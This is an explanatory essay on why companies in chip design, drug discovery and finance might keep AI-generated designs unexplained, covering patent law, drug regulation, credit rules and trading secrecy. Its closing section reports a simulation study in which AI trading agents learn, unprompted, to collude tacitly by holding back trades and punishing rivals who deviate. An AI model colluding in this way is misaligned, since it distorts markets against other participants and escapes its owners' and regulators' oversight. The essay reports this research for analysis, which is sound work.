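Before a company manufactures a chip, an engineer has to approve the design. Much of the evidence comes from checks that give the same answer every time, such as whether the factory can make the shapes and whether the layout matches the intended circuit diagram. An unusual metal structure also needs a full simulation of its electric and magnetic fields. Saha and colleagues keep that simulation as the final guarantee of correctness in their system, because a layout that looks good can still fail.

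These checks show that a design should work, but not why. An engineer can approve an unexplained filter in good conscience, which makes such designs easier for companies to accept. But Zhou and Sengupta note that when a pixelated design fails, or behaves differently once manufactured, engineers have no established method for finding the cause. Sengupta has also warned that the AI can invent elements that don't work, which human designers then have to correct.

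For this reason, the people who build these tools are trying to make the results more readable. Saha and colleagues say that among the many layouts with the same behaviour, they want ones that engineers can manufacture and interpret. Sengupta's group has gone further, according to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*. Its newer system has one mode that produces highly unconventional layouts for performance and another that produces layouts that look more like traditional designs and are therefore easier to analyse, debug and validate.

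Because many layouts can do the same job, engineers should sometimes find a readable one that is as small, efficient and cheap as the unconventional one. A company that still used the unconventional layout would need some reason other than performance, so its choice could show what it prefers. Researchers could look for such cases in companies' design records if the companies agreed to share them.

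## Drug discovery, patents and unexplained molecules

A drug company can't hide its molecule for long. Patent offices usually publish an application, including the molecule's chemical structure, 18 months after the company files it, and once the drug is on sale any competitor can buy and analyse it. Opacity can therefore protect only knowledge of how the molecule acts in the body, why the AI model proposed it and how the company built the model.

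A laboratory can know how it built a model, and have evidence of how a compound works, without knowing why the model chose that compound. In 2020 researchers at MIT used a neural network to look for antibiotics and found halicin, which, according to R&D World, had been developed as a possible diabetes treatment. The researchers published their method, and laboratory experiments suggested that halicin kills bacteria by disrupting the electrical and chemical gradient across their membranes, but this did not explain why the network had ranked halicin so highly.

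Patent offices, drug regulators and competitors see different parts of this knowledge.

| | Patent | Drug regulator | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The molecule | Must teach others to make and use it | Receives the full test data | Can read the patent or analyse the drug |
| How it acts in the body | Optional | Wants what the company knows, but accepts "unknown" | Can investigate in its own laboratory |
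| Why the model proposed it | Optional | Rarely asks | Sees only what the company publishes |
| How the company built the model | Necessary only for a patent on the model | Asks if the model produced evidence for approval | Sees only what the company publishes or patents |

A company gains little protection from not knowing how its own drug works, because a competitor with the molecule can find out. The only things the company can keep secret for long are the model and how it arrived at the molecule.

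### Patents without a theory

A US patent ends with numbered claims, which define what nobody else may make, use or sell. The rest of the document has to teach a skilled person to make and use what the claims cover, a requirement called enablement. The inventor doesn't have to know why the invention works. *Patenting the Unexplained* (Seymore, 2019) traces this rule to the nineteenth century. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a patent on a carriage tyre that resisted tipping, although the inventor had not explained the physics. The court wrote that an inventor may be "baldly empirical, seeing nothing beyond his experiments and result". In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for someone who had found that Bag Balm, an ointment for cows' irritated udders, could treat baldness in people. The inventor could say how much to apply and when to expect hair growth, but could only guess why it worked.

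An AI-designed molecule fits this rule easily because the company supplies its structure, a way to make it and test results that support its use. IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025) notes that patents on new compounds generally don't have to describe the discovery process.

Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal (2025) argue that an AI system's logic often cannot be described in the detail that patent law requires, and that inventors may respond by keeping the whole inventive process secret rather than seek patents. They offer no data on whether this is happening, and their argument applies much better to patents on AI models than to patents on molecules.

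A company that wants to patent its model has to disclose a lot about it. The law firm Sterne Kessler describes a 2024 case, Ex parte Lev, in which the patent office's appeal board rejected an application for a neural network that detects anomalies. The examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the network's layout and the loss functions (the formulas that training tries to minimise). The applicant argued that the AI components could be treated as a black box because only the data manipulation was new. The board disagreed, even though more than 10,000 publications already covered that type of network.

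The application in Lev left out facts about how to build the model, which a developer ordinarily knows. Nobody asked the applicant to explain why the trained network gave particular answers. The case gives a drug company a reason to keep its model secret instead of patenting it, but no reason to avoid understanding it.

Patent law encourages companies to file before they understand their inventions. Since 2013 the United States has generally given a patent to the first inventor to file, so a company that spends a year studying how its molecule acts may lose the patent to a rival that files sooner. Seymore treats this rush to file as one cause of uninformative patents. But a company can continue its research after filing, so the rule gives it no reason to avoid learning how the molecule acts.

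### Why an explanation can widen a patent

A patent on a single molecule may be worth little if a rival can change one atom and sell the result. This problem may be getting worse. *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026) discusses "super-fast followers", competitors that can quickly analyse a published invention and then pursue related drugs and patents of their own. A company facing such rivals will want to claim a whole family of molecules, and an explanation of why its molecule works helps it do so.

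The leading case is Amgen v. Sanofi (2023). Amgen's patents covered every antibody that attached to certain spots on the protein PCSK9 and stopped it from binding to a cholesterol receptor. According to the USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), Amgen gave the structures of 26 such antibodies but claimed millions. To find the others, scientists would have had to make candidates and test them one by one. The Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid, on the principle that "the more one claims, the more one must enable".

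The court also said that a few examples might be enough if the patent discloses "some general quality" that runs through the whole family and makes its members suited to their purpose. Suppose an AI system proposes 26 molecules that all block a protein, and nobody knows what they have in common. The company can claim those 26. If the company learns that they all work because a particular ring fits into a particular pocket, it can tell other chemists which changes will preserve the effect, and it has a much better argument for claiming the rest of the family.

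Broad claims are harder still to defend in unpredictable fields, because predictability is one factor judges consider when deciding whether a patent leaves too much experimentation to the reader. In Baxalta v. Genentech, decided after Amgen, the patent described 11 antibodies and a method of making and screening more. The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, said that such trial and error was unreasonable. McDermott (2026), in *CAFC Affirms Lack of Enablement Ruling Due to Gaps in Specification*, reports that in July 2026 the same court upheld a ruling against claims in two Wyeth patents on cancer treatment.

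Seymore proposes building on this by letting inventors choose to disclose how and why an invention works in return for broader claims. Courts already accept much of this reasoning, though a company may not need a complete theory to get broad claims. A structural feature that reliably predicts the effect could be enough, and a family of molecules defined by chemical structure is usually easier to enable than one defined, like Amgen's, by what its members do. The idea that companies study mechanisms to win broader patents is also an inference, and they have plenty of other reasons to study them.

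### Surprise as an argument for a patent

A patent applicant must also show that the invention would not have been obvious to a skilled person. If a new molecule closely resembles a known one, chemists would expect it to behave similarly, and the patent office may call it obvious. The applicant can argue that the new molecule is unexpectedly better. IPKat suggests that using AI could support this argument when a system finds benefits that nobody expected.

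An applicant can therefore benefit if no theory predicted the result. But only theory available to the field before the application matters, so a company can privately work out why its molecule is so effective without making the molecule less surprising to everybody else. Publishing the theory could harm the company's later applications, since related molecules might then look obvious. The company therefore has a reason to delay publication, but it would still want to have the theory.

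Arguing that a molecule's behaviour was surprising can also conflict with claiming a broad family of related molecules. An applicant who tells the patent office that nobody could have predicted how one molecule would behave will find it awkward to argue that a skilled chemist could predict the behaviour of a million related ones.

AI may eventually weaken the argument. The lawyer Ryan Abbott argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that once inventive machines are standard tools, courts should assume that the skilled person has one. A molecule that any competent AI system would suggest might then count as obvious, even if no chemist could explain why it works. The legal value of surprise is well established, but any claim that AI will raise or lower it is still a prediction.

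### The need for a human inventor

US law allows only people to be inventors. Abbott represented the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who tried to name his AI system as the sole inventor of a food container and lost in the Federal Circuit in 2022. The USPTO's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), classes AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, that may generate ideas for the person using them. A person must still have conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Examiners presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors.

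Under this standard, an inventor doesn't have to know why a molecule works but must do more than watch a machine produce it. Noonan's *AI-Generated Inventions* lists activities that probably don't meet it by themselves, such as giving the AI a broad goal, noticing afterwards that its output is useful, or testing that output. No US appeals court has yet struck down a patent because generative AI conceived the invention, but the risk is serious. Steptoe's *An AI Designed Drug Enters Phase III* points out that a mistaken list of inventors can usually be corrected, but that if the AI did the conceiving there may be no person to add. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that a patent is invalid if its list of inventors is wrong and can't be corrected.

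Companies could respond by playing down what their AI did. Le Fil IA's *Quand une IA conçoit un médicament, à qui revient le mérite ?* (2026) reports that Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, said in a press release that its generative AI platform had discovered its lung drug, rentosertib, but named five people, including its chief executive, as inventors in the patent application. The contrast is well documented, but it doesn't establish that Insilico understated the AI's role to the patent office, because the law gave it no way to name the AI and its scientists had made real choices. Insilico's press releases may also exaggerate what the AI did, since the company sells AI drug discovery.

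Hiding the AI's role would also be risky. According to Noonan, applicants generally don't have to disclose that they used AI unless it matters to patentability, as it does when the AI produced the contributions they credit to a person. Knowingly naming the wrong inventor can make a patent unenforceable, and an opponent in a later lawsuit can demand records of how the company used its AI.

Those records give a company mixed incentives about explanations. Lawyers such as Noonan advise scientists to keep dated notes of their hypotheses, their prompts and their reasons for rejecting or changing the AI's suggestions. Insilico's general counsel, Joanna Wang, has described how the company documents what each inventor contributed. Such notes partly explain why the company chose one molecule over others. But a detailed trace of how the model arrived at the molecule might help a challenger argue that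 the AI conceived it. A company worried about this would want to record its scientists' thinking in full but keep little record of what its model did. This seems to be the clearest way patent law could make a missing explanation valuable, but it is an inference from the rules, and nobody appears to have measured whether companies behave this way.

Noonan also suggests trade secrecy where no person qualifies as an inventor. Secrecy could protect a model or a manufacturing process, but hardly a drug whose structure anyone can determine. Without a patent, the company's main protection would be the few years in which regulators won't let generic manufacturers rely on its trial data. Large drug companies are unlikely to pay much for such a molecule. *Data and delivery* (Woutersen, 2025) reports that the head of intellectual property at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, thinks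 questions about inventorship could decide whether billion-dollar deals succeed.

The problem is smaller in Europe. The European Patent Office also requires a human inventor, but one of its appeal boards observed in February 2026 that how an invention was made "apparently plays no role" in the European system.

### What drug companies publish

The best-documented case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that in a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after treatment. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to patients. Only about a quarter of the patients received that dose. The drug is now entering phase III, the large trials that usually come before approval.

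Insilico's scientists described the drug's discovery in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024. Steptoe's account of the process runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI platform called PandaOmics searched for proteins involved in fibrosis. Its top-ranked kinase, a type of signalling protein, was TNIK.
2. The scientists chose the pocket on TNIK that the drug should fill.
3. A second platform, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules for that pocket. The scientists added a further chemical requirement to narrow the results.
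4. They selected the most promising candidates, then made and tested them.

Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target, TNIK, to a molecule ready for the studies that precede human trials. It knows that the molecule, rentosertib, blocks TNIK, and it has published evidence that this reduces scarring in animals. It has also published the criteria by which it selected the molecule. Nobody has explained why one of the generative models put those particular atoms together, and there is no sign that Insilico knows why and is hiding it.

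Insilico left its account of the discovery out of the patent that IPKat examined, although including it might have strengthened the application in Europe. IPKat suggests that the account might have revealed infringement of somebody else's AI patent or invited a challenge over inventorship. Insilico published the account in a journal despite these risks. A company that wants pharmaceutical partners for its AI has to show that the AI works. IPKat expects traditional drug companies, which sell only the drug, to be more secretive about how they find their molecules.

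Isomorphic Labs has become more secretive as its technology has become more valuable. It grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code in 2021. In February 2026 Isomorphic released a technical report on its own drug design engine. The company said the engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. The report included benchmark results but left out the design and training details a competitor would need to rebuild the engine.

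Isomorphic knows how it built the engine but keeps that explanation secret. The engine predicts where a molecule will sit on a protein and how tightly it will bind, which gives the company's chemists an account of how a proposed drug should act. They may well not know why the network makes a particular prediction. Isomorphic therefore probably withholds some explanations and lacks others, but its secrecy is evidence only about the ones it withholds.

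OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes a different approach, in which general-purpose models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates.

OpenAI may have a written record of its model's reasoning without having an explanation of why a particular protein worked. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, and the reasoning would explain those successes only if it distinguished them from the other 89%. The specialised models produce no written reasoning.

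### What understanding is worth

Most drugs that enter human trials fail, often because the company was wrong about the biology. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success*, found that drug programmes with support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to the market. A programme has such support if variants in the gene for the drug's target are linked to the disease in people.

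Suppose a drug without genetic support has an 8% chance of approval and would earn $1 billion if approved. With genetic support, its chance of approval would be about 21%, and its expected earnings would rise from $80 million to $208 million. Avoiding the genetic evidence to prevent leaks would make sense only if the company expected leaks to cost it more than the $128 million difference, which is less likely because much of that evidence is already public.

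The genetics may not cause all of the difference, because companies may choose genetically supported targets for diseases that are easier to treat. Genetic support is also knowledge about the target, and a company can have it while using a completely opaque model to design the molecule. The figure is strong evidence that drug companies benefit from understanding the disease, but it provides little evidence about what they would gain from understanding the model.

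Antibiotic researchers have tested whether explaining a model's choices is useful. In *Discovery of a Structural Class of Antibiotics With Explainable Deep Learning* (2023), Wong and colleagues measured the effects of about 39,000 compounds on bacteria, trained neural networks on the results and used them to score 12 million more compounds. A search algorithm then pruned each of the highest-scoring molecules to find a small piece that the networks would still score highly. The researchers used these pieces to group the candidates and tested 283 compounds. They found a new class of antibiotics, including one that reduced infections with drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* in mice.

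The explanation pointed the researchers to a family of related molecules, rather than just a list ranked by score. This shared structure is also closer to the "general quality" that the Supreme Court asked for in Amgen. However, the explanation covered only why the networks favoured the compounds, and the team had to run separate experiments to learn how the compounds kill bacteria.

AI is making those experiments quicker too. In 2025 researchers at McMaster University and MIT used an AI model to predict which bacterial protein a new antibiotic, enterololin, attaches to, then confirmed the prediction in the laboratory. This took about six months, compared with the two years it can take. As with chip layouts, cost becomes a weaker excuse for not investigating as the work gets cheaper. But most of this research comes from universities, where scientists earn credit for explaining things and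 have no product to protect.

### What drug regulators ask

A company doesn't need to know how a drug works to sell it. US law requires the company to show that the drug is safe and to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it is effective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a drug's label to summarise what is known about its mechanism and to state when the mechanism is unknown. The label for lithium, which doctors have prescribed for bipolar disorder for decades, states that its mechanism is unknown. The European Union's standard product summary likewise includes the mechanism if it is known.

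Not knowing how a drug works can still make approval slower and more expensive. In 2006 an experimental antibody called TGN1412 made six healthy volunteers in London critically ill within hours of their first dose. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now asks companies planning a first human trial to consider how the drug acts and how uncertain they are about it. A company that knows less may have to start with a lower dose and increase it more slowly. In the United States, draft FDA guidance from 2023 describes when a company can rely on one large trial plus confirmatory evidence instead of the usual two trials. Evidence about the drug's mechanism can count as confirmatory, so explaining how a drug works can save a company the tens of millions of dollars that a second trial can cost.

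Regulators ask about AI mainly when they will rely on evidence a model produces, such as a prediction of which trial patients are likely to suffer a side effect. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks the company to define the question the model is used to answer, and to assess the risk based on how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The company then has to supply evidence that the model is credible, with more evidence for higher risks. The draft expressly excludes the use of AI in drug discovery.

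The EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI covers drug discovery but generally treats it as low risk, because a poor model at that stage mostly wastes the company's own money. Stricter principles apply if the results become part of the evidence for approval. For models that matter to regulators, the EMA prefers transparent ones but may accept an opaque one if the developer can show that transparent models don't perform well enough. A company with an equally accurate transparent model would therefore have trouble justifying an opaque one. In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which include documenting where data came from and matching the checks on a model to its risk.

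Neither agency generally requires a company to explain why a model proposed a molecule. By the time a drug reaches them, laboratory, animal and human studies have tested the molecule itself, and its safety and effectiveness don't depend on where the idea came from. A company can therefore design drugs with an opaque model without having to justify that choice to a drug regulator.

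## Finance, where lenders must give reasons and traders need not

An American bank that turns down a loan application must tell the applicant why, but a hedge fund that uses a similar model to pick shares doesn't have to give anyone a reason. Finance is therefore a good place to see how a duty to explain affects firms' choices, although lenders and traders also differ in other ways.

### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

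The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, entitles people to a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice, when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the main reasons and to be specific, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation of the rule.

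In the notice, the lender has to explain why it refused the applicant, but not why its criteria predict repayment. If a lender counts the age of a car against an applicant, it must say so even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan, and the lender may not know either.

A traditional scorecard adds up points, so the main reasons are easy to find. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for the length of her credit history, against an average of 55. She gets 30 for her existing debt, against an average of 50, and 25 for recent loan applications, against an average of 30. She falls short by 35, 20 and 5 points, so the lender would list her short credit history first in the notice and her debt second.

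This method fails when factors interact. A model might predict a 2% risk of default for everyone except people with both heavy debts and a new job, for whom it predicts 12%. Removing either factor would lower the prediction by the full 10 percentage points. Shapley values, a popular post-hoc method, average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added, so each factor gets 5 of the 10 points. This convention is reasonable, but other methods may divide the points differently. With hundreds of interacting inputs, the choice of method can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

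### The state of the rules in 2026

In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular about such models. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, this applied even when the lender itself could not identify the model's reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The CFPB (2024) also said that lenders may not pick the nearest item from its sample list of reasons if that item doesn't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

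The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and rejected applicants can still sue. But the withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit warning about post-hoc explanations, so a lender with an opaque model and a plausible ranking of inputs probably has less to fear from the regulator than in 2022.

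A more recent rule affects what lenders gain by not knowing. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* says the rule, in force since 21 July 2026, removes the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because it hurt one group more than another, even if the lender never intended this. None of the three changes Cooley lists involves adverse action notices.

Suppose a lender's model refuses women twice as often as men with similar finances. Under the effects test, a claimant could start from the refusal rates, and the lender would have to justify its model. Without the test, the claimant generally has to show that the lender treated women differently because of their sex. A lender that never looked into the pattern is now better off than before, while one that investigated and kept the model is worse off. Mortgage lenders still have to consider the Fair Housing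 Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 covers unintended discrimination.

The new rule may not last, because four organisations have asked a federal court to block it in National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026). One of them, SolasAI, sells software that tests models for discrimination, so it has a commercial interest in lenders wanting to know whether their models discriminate.

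### How the duty affects which models lenders use

A lender that has to give reasons can use a scorecard, restrict a more complex model so that reasons are easier to extract, or use an unrestricted model and explain it afterwards. Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, took the second approach and patented a neural network in which the predicted risk can move in only one direction as each input rises. More missed payments can therefore never improve a score, and Equifax can calculate reasons much as it would for a scorecard. Equifax would have had much less incentive to invent this if lenders did not have to give reasons.

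The duty's overall effect on lenders' choices is hard to measure. Lenders had to give reasons decades before they began using machine learning, so researchers can't compare their models before and after the rule. Lenders also have other grounds for caution, such as wanting a model that still works in a recession.

Lenders can meet the duty to give reasons without understanding their models deeply. A lender can automate its notices, and no one on its staff has to read them. The loan officers who skipped explanations in Chan's experiment could have done so even at a bank that sent every rejected applicant a lawful notice.

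### How much accuracy interpretable credit models give up

Most studies find that interpretable credit models are only slightly less accurate than opaque ones, so accuracy alone is usually a weak reason for a lender to choose an opaque model.

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, ran a competition with Google and several universities. Contestants had to build an opaque model from data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity loans and then explain it. A team from Duke University submitted an interpretable model instead. Rudin and Radin (2019) report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* that the team had found that the best opaque models and simpler ones differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which was within the margin of error. The team's model sorted the data into groups such as missed payments, scored each group and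 combined the scores. Rudin is a leading advocate of interpretable models, but other researchers can check the result because FICO released the data.

A larger study found a small advantage for opaque models. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared logistic regression, the standard statistical method behind many scorecards, with a random forest on more than nine million American mortgages. The random forest ranked a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who did not only about one percentage point more often. In *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* (2022), Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues recovered much of this kind of gain by adding a few simple rules from short decision trees to a logistic regression, while keeping the model readable.

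These studies use tables of data that credit bureaus have already cleaned and summarised. An opaque model might do much better on raw bank transactions, where it has to find the useful patterns itself.

Small gains in accuracy can still be worth a lot to a large lender. A bank that lends $1 billion a year would lose $20 million annually if 4% of the loans defaulted and it lost half of the money on those. An opaque model that cut the losses by 5% would save it $1 million a year. If the bank couldn't give accurate reasons and its customers brought a class action, the Act would cap punitive damages at $500,000, or 1% of the bank's net worth if that is less. The bank might also have to pay for actual losses and legal fees, and a regulator could order it to change the model. Even so, the penalty for having no explanation may be smaller than the gain from a modest improvement in accuracy.

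### Banks that don't understand models they bought

Banks often don't build their own models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms' conduct. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some method to explain it. The most popular methods were rankings of inputs (72%) and Shapley values (64%). But among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they understood the technology partially and only 34% said they understood it completely.

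These figures are consistent if many firms have explanations of individual outputs but know little about the model behind them. The survey attributes the lack of understanding largely to third-party models, which made up a third of all uses of AI. In many cases, then, the vendor probably has at least part of the missing explanation, such as what data the model was trained on and how it was tested, but keeps it secret. Perhaps nobody knows why the trained model gives a particular answer. The survey can't separate what vendors withhold from what nobody knows.

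Banks have become more dependent on vendors since then. The two regulators published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. It had responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered every question. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), third parties supplied 39% of firms' AI systems and 53% of the systems firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. The mix of firms changed between surveys, so part of the increase may not be real.

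凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article on the same survey, reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances about safety. The 24% isn't comparable with the 34% from 2024, because the 2024 question covered all of a firm's AI.

DIGIT reports that 34% of firms named limited transparency as a constraint on adopting third-party AI. This suggests that those firms don't welcome opacity, although firms answering their own regulator have a reason to sound careful. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, describes research suggesting that many banks will accept AI decisions they can't explain. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, took part in that research.

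Similar concerns arise in other countries. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CCAF, describes AI as rapidly becoming central to finance. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's account of a global survey, reports that lack of explainability ranked among the top risks and that regulators, firms and vendors had distinctly different views of the main risks.

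### What American bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, American supervisors relaxed their expectations for how banks test and control their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had set out those expectations since 2011. Two other bank regulators issued the same text, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

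Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so banks must decide for themselves how to control them. In an accompanying notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, promised to request information on how banks use AI and cancelled 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

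For other AI models, the guidance changes how a bank should examine whether a model is conceptually sound. With a traditional model, the bank checks the theory behind it. The regulators now say that interpretability measures, or comparisons with other models, may be more practical in some cases. This is sensible for a neural network that was never based on an economic theory, but a comparison could show that a model performs well without explaining why. The guidance also doesn't specify which interpretability measures are good enough, and Méloux and colleagues found that some popular ones produce plausible explanations even of random networks.

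The regulators also acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology. They did so in 2011 too, when they told banks in SR 11-7 to rely more on testing where they lacked full access. But they also told banks to require vendors to supply evidence of how they had developed a model. Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes "developing an understanding of the vendor model", but each bank must work out how to do that, so a small bank negotiating with a large vendor has lost a useful argument for seeing the vendor's documents.

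### Who gains when the vendor knows and the bank does not

The vendor gains most from keeping its product unexplained. A bank that doesn't know which data and methods matter will find it hard to build a replacement or tell whether a rival's product is better, so it is likely to keep paying.

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that companies profit from opaque models and have little incentive to develop interpretable ones, because customers may not pay for a model they can see is simple. Her example is a set of three short rules, based on age, sex and criminal record, that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret program used in the Loomis case. Anyone can memorise those rules, so it is difficult to charge for them.

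This is a reason to sell opaque models even when the vendor isn't worried about a lawsuit. But the vendor only needs to keep the customer from understanding the model. It would still want to understand the model for its own use, since that would help it fix errors and build the next version. The exception is a vendor that avoids looking for a simple model because finding one would show its customers that they were overpaying, though even that vendor could find one and not tell them.

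The bank's gain is less clear. It saves the cost of employing experts, and its managers can blame the vendor if something goes wrong. But the bank remains responsible for its loan decisions. Vendors often cap their liability by contract, so the bank may have to pay for errors it couldn't have detected.

A lender can't lawfully use a credit score without reasons, so the vendor has to supply some. For decades, FICO has provided a short list of the factors that most affected each score while keeping the full formula secret. These lists give competitors little help, because they contain neither the weights nor the exact change that would reverse the decision. The law therefore gives vendors an incentive to make individual scores explainable, but still lets them protect the model.

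### Why traders keep their strategies secret

A trading strategy loses value when others use it. If a fund knows that certain shares tend to rise on Fridays, it can buy them on Thursday. Once enough funds do the same, the price rises on Thursday and the profit disappears. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 patterns that academics had found in share prices. Compared with the periods covered by the original studies, returns were 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop may have occurred because some patterns were partly luck. The further drop suggests that investors read the papers and traded on them.

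A rival can profit from the Friday pattern without knowing why it exists, so a fund has a reason for secrecy whether or not it understands its strategy. Traders also resist showing regulators strategies they do understand. In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed a rule that would let it inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The industry objected strongly, and the regulator abandoned the plan in 2020.

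Traders who understand a strategy can take it to a competitor. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, accusing them of taking a valuable options strategy. The case revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. The parties settled, but press coverage of the lawsuit led India's securities regulator to look at Jane Street's trading, and in 2025 the regulator accused the firm of manipulating a share index. Jane Street denied this. If nobody had understood the strategy, the traders could not have explained it to Millennium, though they might still have taken the code.

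Some traders have openly valued patterns they couldn't explain. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), by 1997 more than half of the new trading signals found by the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies were not fully understood by its staff. Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, told Sebastian Mallaby for *More Money Than God* (2010) that the signals it had traded longest made no sense. Otherwise, he said, somebody else would have found them.

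Finance comes closer than the other two industries to stating a preference for unexplainable designs. Suppose two signals are equally profitable today, but only one has an obvious economic explanation. Rivals have a 40% chance each year of discovering that one and a 10% chance of discovering the other. On average, the first will last two and a half years and the second ten, so a fund should choose the second.

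But the fund probably wouldn't refuse a private explanation of the signal it chose. A firm that tests 10,000 meaningless patterns and keeps those with less than a 1% chance of arising by luck will keep about 100. An explanation would help it tell which signals are real and when one is about to stop working. Mercer valued a signal that other people couldn't explain. A fund would be better off without an explanation only if it feared that the explanation would leak, and a small, well-paid staff makes that less likely.

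Trading firms are also cautious about giving AI control. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of firms in the 2026 British survey expected to use AI agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. According to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

A trading algorithm could also make money in a way its owner would rather not know about. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which AI traders learned by trial and error. The traders had better information than the rest of the market about an asset's value. Although they couldn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, they learned to hold back their trades and earned more than they would have under competition.

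A simplified example shows why two traders earn more if both hold back. Both know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, and every unit they buy raises the price by 0.1. If each buys the amount that maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, each buys about 33 units and makes a profit of 111. If both hold back and buy 25, each makes 125. But either could then cheat by buying 37.5 units, which would raise its own profit to about 141 and cut the other's to 94.

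Dou and colleagues found two ways the algorithms kept holding back. In one, prices revealed enough about what others were doing that the algorithms learned to punish cheating. If the price moved more than it should have, they traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable.

The other way resulted from a flaw in how the algorithms learned. Large trades have more variable profits, because a random price movement affects every unit. If a large trade does badly by chance, the algorithm lowers its estimate of how profitable large trades are and stops making them, so it never gets the data to correct that estimate. If the trade does well by chance, the algorithm keeps making large trades and soon corrects its estimate. Over time the algorithms come to avoid large trades more than they should. When all of them share this flaw, they trade less and profits stay high.

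Both results come from simulations in which simple algorithms had a very long time to learn in a market with fixed rules. Real markets change faster and contain many more kinds of trader. Dou and colleagues' work is good evidence that such collusion is possible, but doesn't establish that it is happening.

The law would be hard to apply to it either way. The main American law against collusion, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement, and there was none between these algorithms. Rules against market manipulation usually require intent, which raises the problems that Bathaee described.

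A fund in this position wouldn't create an agreement by finding out why its algorithm holds back, and American law generally allows firms to take account of how their competitors are likely to behave. But finding out adds more risk under the rules on manipulation, particularly if the fund sees that its algorithm is distorting prices and leaves it running.

Where the collusion comes from a flaw in learning, an explanation would be valuable to any one fund because it would show that avoiding large trades was a mistake. In the example, the fund could buy 37.5 units and earn 141 instead of 125, as long as the other algorithm didn't react. But if both funds learned this, they would end up back at 111 each. The funds would be better off as a group if nobody understood the algorithms, yet each has a reason to find out. They could protect their profits by agreeing not to look, but the Sherman Act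 might forbid that agreement.

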